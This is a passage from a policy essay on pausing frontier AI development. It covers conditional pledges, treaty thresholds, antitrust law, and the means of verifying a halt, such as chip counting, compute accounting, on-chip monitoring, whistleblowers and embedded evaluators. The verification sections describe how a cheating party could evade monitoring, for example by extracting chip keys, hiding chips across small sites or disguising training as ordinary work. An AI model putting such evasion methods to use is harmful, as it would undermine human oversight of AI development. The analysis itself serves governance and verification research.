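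Susanne Lohmann proposed a related design for central banks in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). The government appoints Rogoff's strict banker but can overrule her if it accepts a penalty. She sets policy as she likes in ordinary times, but in an extreme crisis she gives the government just enough of what it wants that overruling her isn't worth the penalty. A law halting AI could include a similar override clause, with a penalty such as an automatic election or the resignation of the minister who used it.

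The gold standard had an effective escape clause, which let governments suspend it in an emergency. Britain stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, during its war with France, and resumed in 1821 at the old rate. In *The Gold Standard as a Rule* (1995), Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland argue that investors tolerated such suspensions because everyone could see the emergency and governments were expected to return to the old rate afterwards, as many did.

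A government that suspends the gold standard can later restore the old price of gold, but one that suspends a halt on AI can't easily restore the old level of capability, because any model trained during the suspension still exists afterwards. An escape clause for AI should therefore begin with steps that the government can reverse, such as letting the armed forces make more use of existing models, and leave new training until last.

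Suspensions also tend to last. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Under American law, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a president who vetoes its attempt to end an emergency. A halt would be safer if a suspension expired after, say, 90 days unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to extend it.

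## Pledges to stop on condition that others stop

The usual objection to stopping AI development alone is that someone else would carry on, and a national law can't halt developers in other countries. A conditional pledge is meant to meet that objection: the promiser will stop, but only if named others, or enough others, stop too. Companies, researchers and campaigners have proposed such pledges for AI, and Europe's socialist parties tried something similar before the First World War.

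### The assurance contract

Economists call this kind of promise an assurance contract. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok 1998) explains it with a town that needs a six-foot dike to hold back a flood, where a lower dike would be useless. Each person gains 900 if everyone helps. Someone who stays at home while the others build gains 950, and someone who works on a dike that is never finished loses 100.

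When a town needs a dike, some people stay at home because they hope to benefit from their neighbours' work. Others would gladly help but doubt that anyone else will turn up. The mayor can remove this doubt by announcing that work will begin only if enough people come to the town hall. If he says that work will begin only if everyone comes, he also removes the first group's reason to stay at home, because a single absence would prevent the dike from being built.

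That rule is fragile. One mistake floods the town, and if walking to the town hall is a nuisance, people who expect the plan to fail will stay at home and make it fail. Tabarrok proposes that an organiser pay a bonus to everyone who signed up if too few people sign. Signing is then the better choice whatever the others decide. In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), he reports that these bonuses worked in laboratory experiments he ran with two colleagues.

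### Five developers

Suppose five frontier developers must each choose between halting and racing, with these invented payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff to the developer |
|---|---|
| All five race | 0 |
| All five halt | 3 |
| It halts while another races | −4 |
| It races while the other four halt | 5 |

Suppose also that a developer gets 0 if it races alongside at least one other. Each developer then does better by racing, whatever the others do. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other four halt, and 0 instead of −4 if any of them races. So all five race and get 0, although each would get 3 if they all halted.

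Developers with no wish to cheat may also race if they doubt that the others will halt. Suppose a developer sees no value in winning while the others have stopped. It still does better by halting only if there is more than a 57 per cent chance that all four others will halt. If the four decide independently, each has to be about 87 per cent likely to halt.

The developers could instead sign a pledge that takes effect only when all five have signed. If one refuses, the others keep racing and get 0, so no developer can lose 4 by signing. If everyone signs, they can get 3.

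The pledge assures each developer that the others will join the halt, but not that they will keep it. Once the halt begins, any of the five can get 5 by secretly racing, and the other four then lose 4 each. A developer that plans to cheat will sign as readily as an honest one, so an honest developer should sign only if it thinks each of the others is at least 87 per cent likely to keep the halt.

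Tabarrok's bonus would attract more signatures without solving this problem, because his contract assumes that people who sign can be made to pay. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models countries that promise to match one another's cuts in emissions. If they are free to break their promises, emissions are the same as with no agreement. In the game above, a penalty of more than 2 would be enough to deter cheating if it were certain to be imposed, which would require someone able to detect cheating and punish it.

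### Thresholds in treaties

Many treaties have a minimum participation clause, under which the treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. The Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of climate-warming chemicals, needed 20 ratifications. It reached that number in November 2017 (UNEP, 2017) and took effect in January 2019.

A minimum-participation clause puts pressure on a reluctant state only if that state believes the others would do nothing if it stayed out. *International Climate Change Agreements*, part of an assessment by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, concludes that this threat is rarely credible. Treaties also usually attract more members than the minimum, so one state usually can't block the agreement by staying out. The clause does more to coordinate willing states than to bring in unwilling ones.

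In the five-developer game the threat is credible because four developers that halted while the fifth raced would each lose 4. It would be less credible if the four thought that each additional racer made a catastrophe more likely. They might then halt anyway, and the fifth, knowing this, could refuse to sign.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes several conditional promises on climate that changed little. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a carbon tax if the other rich countries did, and dropped the idea when they refused. Before the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 it offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the others did the same, but agreed to 8. In 2007 the European Union promised a cut of 20 per cent by 2020 whatever happened, and 30 per cent if other rich countries matched it, but it never raised the target to 30.

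The Kyoto Protocol had a participation threshold, based partly on how much of the rich countries' emissions its members produced. After the United States refused to ratify it, the treaty needed almost every other large emitter to join to reach that threshold. Canada and Japan made their ratification conditional on generous credit for carbon absorbed by land and forests. Canada then ratified, and by 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target. The high threshold gave the last states to join the power to weaken the terms, but did not make them comply.

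The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did better by threatening to ban trade with non-members in the chemicals that destroy ozone. The threat worked so well that members never had to carry it out. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that such sanctions make it worth joining a treaty once enough others have joined. The countries that make advanced AI chips could likewise refuse to sell them to countries outside a halt. But the ozone treaty also opened a new market for the companies that made the old chemicals, because they were well placed to sell the replacements, and a halt to AI would offer developers no similar benefit.

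### The socialist parties in 1914

The Second International, a federation of socialist and labour parties, resolved at Stuttgart in August 1907 that if war threatened, workers and their members of parliament should do all they could to prevent it. If war came anyway, they were to work to end it quickly and use the crisis to bring down capitalism. The parties repeated the pledge at Basel in November 1912, during a war in the Balkans.

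French delegates at Stuttgart had wanted to commit the parties to a general strike. The Germans refused because they feared their government would suppress them, so the resolution let each party choose whatever means it thought most effective. In July 1914 a French party congress backed a strike against war, provided workers in the other countries involved struck at the same time. The International was due to meet in August, but war broke out first.

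Germany's Social Democrats were the largest of the parties, with more than a million members and 110 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag. On 1 August they sent Hermann Müller to Paris to find out whether they and the French Socialists could vote the same way on war funding. He told the French that he did not expect his party to vote in favour. The French replied that they could not refuse to fund the defence of a country under attack, and the meeting ended without an agreement. On 3 August the Social Democratic deputies voted 78 to 14 in a party meeting to approve the money. On 4 August both parties voted for war funding in their parliaments.

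Each party feared the payoff of −4 for striking alone. If German workers struck and Russian workers did not, the tsar's army would invade Germany, and the French had the same fear about the Germans. The Russian socialists kept their word. On 8 August their deputies refused to vote for the war and walked out of the Russian parliament, but they had no power to stop the army. The Germans would have needed a promise from the tsar. Similarly, if a government went on building AI itself, a halt agreed between AI companies could fail even though every company kept it.

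Historians disagree about how much these doubts mattered. Carl Schorske, in *German Social Democracy, 1905–1917* (1955), emphasised the caution of party and union officials who had a large organisation to protect. James Joll's *The Second International* (1955) gave more weight to workers' national loyalty. Georges Haupt argued in *Socialism and the Great War* (1972) that the leaders expected the crisis to pass, as earlier ones had, and were unprepared when it did not. Jeffrey Verhey found in *The Spirit of 1914* (2000) that many German workers were anxious about the war and that large crowds had demonstrated against it in late July, which counts against war fever as an explanation.

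Mutual doubt explains the votes in parliament better than it explains the decision of German union leaders to suspend strikes, which they made on 2 August, before the deputies had voted. Schorske's explanation seems to fit that decision better. If he was right, the German party might have broken its pledge even if it had been sure that the French and the Russians would keep theirs, because keeping its own would have put the organisation at risk.

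### Conditional offers to stop AI

Anthropic made the best-known conditional offer on AI on 4 June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The essay warned that recursive self-improvement might come soon. Favaro and Clark wrote that if systems existed to check that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so too. Anthropic promised to do research on such systems and argued, as Kaplan had in February, that a pause by one company would accomplish much less.

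According to the essay, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who judges whether those conditions are met. Anthropic left all three questions open.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing the week before, and that some observers suspected it of stirring up hype. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also noted the timing. Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motives, but it risked little by wording the offer as it did. "We expect that we would" is a prediction about its own behaviour, and nobody can hold Anthropic to the offer until the checking systems exist. Five months later Amodei called pausing undesirable as well as infeasible, so rivals can't be sure that the offer still stands.

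**Coordinated pausing.** Alaga and Schuett had proposed answers to Anthropic's three questions in *Coordinated pausing* in 2023, when they worked with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. A pause would begin when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. Its developer would stop work on it and tell other developers, who would stop work on similar models. They would all resume once the models met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that had triggered the pause.

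The scheme has four versions, which differ in who adjudicates. Each developer could decide for itself under public pressure, the developers could decide together under a contract, they could hire the same auditor, or a regulator could decide by law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor came close to the best balance between what society needed and what developers would accept. They warned that developers that were behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

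They did not say how dangerous a capability had to be to trigger a pause, and research on climate agreements suggests that such gaps matter. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes experiments in which people were unlikely to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe when they did not know where the danger line was. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports another experiment, which suggests that people may need to know the line's position to within 10 to 30 per cent. Nobody can measure an AI model's distance from catastrophe that precisely. Developers could instead agree on a measurable proxy, such as the size of a training run or a score on a named test.

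Campaigners have asked the heads of AI companies to pledge personally to stop if the others do. In September 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office and asked Demis Hassabis to say that he would stop releasing frontier models if the other companies did. In March 2026 protesters at an event in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race asked the chief executives to commit to pausing if all the others would. Hassabis had said in an interview that January he thought he would support a pause on those terms.

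A chief executive gives up nothing by pledging to stop if others stop, so the pledge is weak evidence of sincerity. Refusing is more informative, because a company that cites competition as its reason for not stopping should be willing to stop if all its competitors do. If it still refuses, it must have another reason.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes that employees pledge to stop working on more capable AI for at least *K* months if at least *N* people at every frontier company sign. They could take leave or do only safety research. A website would publish the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies, and would reveal the signatories only if the pledge took effect.

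Secrecy protects people from losing their jobs for a walk-out that never happens. They would still face dismissal after the trigger, and foreign researchers in the United States could have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor. The post also acknowledges that it offers no safe way to verify where people work.

Requiring signatures at every company ensures that no company loses its researchers while the others carry on, but it makes the pledge less likely to take effect. The post lists seven companies, two of them Chinese. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching *N*, the chance that all seven would reach it is 21 per cent. Leaving out the Chinese companies would raise that to 33 per cent, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign. The walk-out would also accomplish less each year as AI takes over more of the research.

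### Telling an offer from an excuse

A conditional pledge is a real offer if its condition could be met and the promiser would then have to act. "We will stop when everyone else does" can serve as an excuse indefinitely, because there will always be some developer that has not stopped, and so the promiser can always say that the condition has not been met.

| Question | Wording that may never be tested | Wording that can be tested |
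|---|---|---|
| Who else must stop? | "Other developers" | Five named companies, and any other that trains a model above a stated size |
| What must they stop? | "Dangerous development" | Training runs above a stated amount of compute |
| Who says that they have? | "In a verifiable manner" | A named inspector, whose finding the promiser accepts in advance |
| When must the promiser act? | No date | Within 30 days of the finding |
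| What ends the halt? | "When it is safe" | A named panel's decision, or a fixed date for reviewing it |

By this standard, Anthropic's June offer is closer to the wording that may never be tested. Anthropic could hardly have done much better at the time, because there was no inspector to name. Its actions since then matter more than the wording. A company that wants its condition to be met can let inspectors into its own data centres first, pay for work on inspection and publish a draft agreement for rivals to sign, none of which it has reason to do if it prefers the condition to remain unmet.

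An offer is also more believable if part of it is unconditional, like the 20 per cent emissions cut that the European Union promised in 2007. A developer could limit its training runs a little now and offer to stop them if others stopped theirs. If nobody responded, it would at least have shown that it could operate under some restraint.

Precise wording can also make an offer less useful. Leaving a developer off the list of companies that must stop could let it take the lead while the others stop, but listing too many can let one reluctant company block the halt. A sensible offer would list every developer that could catch up before the others had time to respond, and include a procedure for adding new ones.

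### Competition law

The companies may break the law if they accept one another's offers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits against the harm. But courts condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the reason for them, and agreements to limit output are a classic example. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and selling products.

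Courts may not accept safety as a justification for the pause. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead thinks that a court might be more lenient about AI, because the risks are catastrophic and would fall on people who have no dealings with the companies. Few companies would want to test this in court, since the penalties include triple damages.

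The legal risk depends on how the pause is arranged. A company that stops on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A signed pact carries the most risk, and separate contracts with a shared auditor fall somewhere in between. Binding commitments, duties to notify rivals, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to last, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed.

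Even a public offer may be legally risky. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had signaled on a call with investors that the company would end a price war if its rival did. An offer to stop training if others stop has a similar structure, though a very different purpose.

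The companies have already run into this problem. In September 2026, the heads of four of them endorsed a slower pace. Nine days later, AP published *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the four companies coordinated to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers.

Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Several experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) favoured this kind of guidance. It would reassure the companies but would not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers in the September case.

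Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers more protection. It lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against competition lawsuits. The government used it in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic. Somebody would have to persuade a president that a pause in AI served national defence, and a later president could withdraw the government's support.

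A general exemption from competition law is the most contentious remedy. Almost all the experts in the Chamber's poll opposed one, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. An agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from newcomers and let them raise prices. An exemption limited to stopping specified training runs, with a government observer at every meeting and a ban on discussing prices or customers, would reduce these risks.

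Congress could avoid the problem by ordering developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds. Felstead points out that obeying a law is not a conspiracy. American courts also generally protect competitors that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would restrain trade. A company that cites competition law as its reason for refusing a pause can therefore apply for a review letter, or join its rivals in asking Congress to impose the pause on all of them.

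## How outsiders could check that AI development has stopped

A government or developer that has promised to stop if others do needs to know whether the others have stopped. Outsiders would have to establish that nobody is training a large new model, hiding a data centre, or doing research that the halt forbids.

A large hidden data centre is the easiest violation to rule out. A site with 100,000 AI chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and nearly all the best chips come from a handful of factories. It is harder to tell what a known data centre is doing, because from outside, training a forbidden model looks much like answering customers' questions. Banned research is the hardest to detect, since a better training method can begin as one person's idea and fit in a short file.

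*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how states such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement. It concluded that checking was probably feasible even at short notice if governments were determined and let inspectors in. Physical access would have to make up for missing technology, because most of the methods it reviewed needed years of further research.

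### What counts as a large training run

Inspectors need a definition of a large training run before they can look for one. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 measures a run by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train the model. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (a trillion trillion). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

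The ceiling is low enough that the treaty would have banned DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models released in 2025 that took about four and five times the permitted amount of training, respectively. Scher and colleagues set it low to stay well short of the danger. Because better methods could produce dangerous models with less training than any fixed ceiling allows, the treaty also restricts research and lets the parties revise the thresholds.

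The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to reach each threshold, assuming each chip carries out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in practice.

| Chips working together | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ |
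|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 128 | 22 hours | 90 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |

A group of 16 chips would take two years to reach the ceiling, but ten such groups secretly linked together would take about ten weeks, and 10,000 hidden chips would take little more than a day. Inspectors would have almost no chance of catching such a short run while it was happening, so they would have to find the chips beforehand.

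### Finding the chips

Six methods could help outsiders check a halt. They differ in what they detect and in how much they expose.

| Method | What it can detect | How a cheat could evade it | What it exposes | Available in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | Chips missing from declared sites | Never declare some of them | Where the chips are, and how many | Yes, where governments allow visits |
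| Intelligence gathering | Undeclared sites and purchases | Scatter chips among small sites | Whatever the spies find | Yes |
| Inspecting data centres | Forbidden training on declared chips | Disguise training as permitted work | Possibly code, data and security arrangements | Visits yes, reliable checks on use no |
| Monitoring built into chips | Chips that move or join a large run | Extract the chip's secret key | As little as a rough location | Not securely enough to stop a state |
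| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that people know, including research | Small loyal teams, or threats | Whatever the witness knows | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Breaches inside a company | Limit their access, or move the work | Nearly everything they see | At Anthropic, and partly at OpenAI |

Counting AI chips would require no new technology. Governments would declare their chips, and inspectors would count them and install cameras to make sure none left their buildings. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

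Chips that dealers have already sold are harder to trace. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the think tank CNAS in 2025, estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a forbidden training run almost every day. A government that planned to cheat could leave smuggled chips out of its declaration, and inspectors who visited only declared sites would find no violation.

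Scher and colleagues would have intelligence agencies and police look for undeclared chips by combining sales records, electricity use and tip-offs. Inspectors could demand to visit a suspicious site. A cheater would spread its chips among small buildings whose electricity use did not stand out. Because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres.

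Satellites and spies can monitor a state without its consent. The American and Soviet arms treaties of 1972 relied on satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. But a government that learns of a breach from a spy may be unable to prove it without exposing the spy, so other countries may not believe the accusation.

### Watching what the chips do

Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. In compute accounting, a data centre logs every job, and inspectors rerun some of them to verify the log. They then add up the chip-hours they could not confirm and check whether those would be enough for a forbidden run.

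Inspectors would have very little room for error at the treaty's ceiling. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year, enough for about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If inspectors confirmed 99 per cent of the work, the unexplained 1 per cent would be enough for three forbidden runs. They would have to confirm about 99.7 per cent to rule out even one. Repeating the jobs could also expose the operator's code and data. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors repeat them in a data centre that both sides trust, which they admit would be hard to arrange.

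Inspectors could instead limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. Chips training a model together constantly exchange large updates to its parameters, whereas a chip running a finished model sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Operators could set this up with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would never see any code.

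A group of 128 chips could reach the treaty's ceiling by itself in 90 days, so the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to examine each one more often than every 90 days. New training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken the limit further.

Chips could also report their own location and use. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from it. Timing its replies to several servers could show roughly where it is. Another proposal is to attach a secure processor to each chip. The processor would record what was in the chip's memory and control which other chips the chip could work with. Its casing would destroy the chip if anybody tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing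 chips.

A chip would sign its location reports with a secret key. A state that extracted the key could sign false reports, and Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security to prevent this. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing software to report its chips' locations, but customers would choose whether to install it.

### What insiders know

Devices on chips cannot detect banned ideas, so Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods, to find banned research. A large project needs many people who understand its purpose, and any of them may reveal it. A government can reduce the risk of exposure by employing a small, loyal team or by threatening informers. Using AI agents to write the code and run the experiments also reduces the risk, because the project then has fewer employees who might object.

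Scher and Thiergart suggest building AI systems that refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work but may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A government that planned to cheat could also train a model without the restriction.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how long insiders can stay silent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, forbids states to develop or stockpile germs and toxins for use as weapons. It does not provide for routine inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

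The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of institutes that worked on biological weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked there. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak, but they could not investigate in the city, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible.

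In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything, but at one site an employee let slip that the laboratory was working with smallpox. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

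The Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected and revealed the Soviet weapons program run by Biopreparat, so whistleblowers alone would be a poor safeguard against a government that controls its people tightly. A secret AI project might also need far fewer staff than Biopreparat did, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. On the other hand, the chips and electricity needed for a large training run are harder to explain away than a weapons laboratory, which can pass for a vaccine plant.

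### South Africa's proof

South Africa had to convince others that it had given up nuclear weapons it had built in secret. It made six bombs, took them apart in 1990 and 1991, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without admitting that they had existed. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then had to establish that there had been no others and that none was left.

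South Africa let the inspectors go anywhere at any time, within reason, and talk to people who had worked on the bombs. The inspectors used the daily records of the plant that made the weapons-grade uranium to calculate how much it could have produced, and compared that amount with what the country still held. The figures did not seem to match at first, but after more work on the records, the inspectors concluded that the difference was within the normal margin of error. They also watched South Africa make its nuclear test shafts unusable, and reported in 1993 that they had found no sign that any uranium or weapons were missing.

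A developer that had stopped training could prove it by handing over its old logs, electricity bills and chip purchases so that inspectors could check them against each other. Proving that it had deleted a dangerous model would be much harder. Inspectors can account for uranium by weighing it, but anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, and one hidden copy is enough to restore the model.

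South Africa also had less to lose from openness than a leading AI power would. The threat from Soviet-backed forces in the region had faded, the country wanted to end its isolation, and no rival was about to overtake it.

### Inspection that exposes too much

Most rivals do not open themselves up like this, and Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to assure the other side that a state is not cheating, but what they see can also help the other side attack that state. States can agree only if some level of inspection gives enough assurance without exposing too much. Coe and Vaynman find evidence for this in the great powers' arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

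UN inspectors in Iraq had to check whether Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. They wanted to see sites that belonged to the security services protecting him, and American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. Saddam had secretly destroyed most of the weapons in 1991, but he kept obstructing the inspectors, and many governments concluded that he was still hiding weapons.

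Suppose a halt is worth 10 to each of two states, and each insists on an 80 per cent chance of catching the other if it cheats. Counting chips gives only a 40 per cent chance, and the inspected state loses security worth 1 to it. Resident inspectors in every data centre give an 85 per cent chance, but the inspected state loses security worth 15, more than the halt is worth. With only these two methods, the states cannot reach an agreement, although both want one. If devices on the chips could give the same 85 per cent chance with a security loss of only 3, the states could agree.

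These figures are invented, but they show why Scher and Thiergart want researchers to start early on methods that let inspectors check what they need to without learning anything else. An inspector who walks through a data centre may learn how to sabotage it, how its operator trains models, or how to steal the models' weights. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty risks leaking sensitive information. A stolen training method would matter less if everyone had really stopped, but it would be valuable to a state that planned to restart.

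### Embedded evaluators

AI companies face the same trade-off with trade secrets. In September, Amodei promised employee-like access to outsiders known as embedded evaluators. They were to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

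Access to the training process matters because tests on finished models can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR published but could demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model design. METR could say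 publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified.

The right to publish was the hardest part to settle. Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication because they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work.

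METR published its first assessment based on extensive access on 5 November. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, far more than the categories it had announced in October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

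METR's evaluation of Anthropic started on 12 August, a month before Amodei's commitment, and lasted eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held some fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the estimate was very uncertain, and they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. If even evaluators inside a company could not measure its speed more precisely, a company that promised pacing could dispute almost any accusation that it had broken its promise.

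A halt would be easier to check than a model's safety, because inspectors would only have to find out whether training was going on. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for judging whether a model is safe, and therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies' safety is premature.

METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. It agreed with Anthropic's August risk report that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could have vetoed another METR review of the same report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and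 Barnes, 2026), but let it appear without redactions.

The redactions in November prevented others from checking METR's reasoning. A committee of British MPs asked for the full assessment, but White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that Anthropic could show the assessment to MPs in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

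OpenAI has offered less than Anthropic, although Altman promised in September to match it. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise because evaluators receive only the access each assessment needs. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but the rule makes interviews much less useful for exposing a breach that left no record.

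### Inspectors without penalties

These evaluators work inside the companies only as long as the companies let them. Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. The October terms strengthened METR's right to publish, but its access still depends on Anthropic's consent. Three days before Amodei made his commitment, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

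Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who are in banks only because governments require them and who would achieve little without the threat of huge fines. He argues that a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron had paid Andersen more for consulting than for auditing.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent when Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, because those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply to work there, and those who earn the same will be paid by people with a stake in Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates it, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better. METR took no money from Anthropic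 for its assessment but accepted free use of the company's models.

Karpf is right that evaluators cannot make a company keep its promise if being caught does it little harm. Their reports would matter more if rivals had made conditional pledges that let them resume development when METR reported a breach or Anthropic ended METR's access. The penalty would then be the loss of the joint pause, which would give a company a reason to keep its evaluators only if it wanted the pause to last.

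### When the government is the promiser

A government can fine a company that shuts out its inspectors, but when the government itself has promised the halt, it appoints the people who check whether it has kept that promise. Its security services could train models in a classified building that the AI regulator isn't allowed to enter, and the government could prosecute anyone who revealed this.

Opposition politicians with access to secret sites would see only what officials showed them. Watchdogs inside the government are easier to remove than opposition politicians. In the first week of his second term, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing within federal agencies. A law letting employees take evidence of a secret AI project to a named parliamentary committee would help, as long as the government could not end the committee's work or prosecute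 the employees.

Foreign inspectors are harder to intimidate because they do not owe their jobs to the government they are checking. They also have a reason to be thorough, since their own country suffers if they miss something. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to be able to verify each other's compliance independently, as well as through a joint body. Each government would then have to let its rival into its most secret buildings, where Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is most severe.

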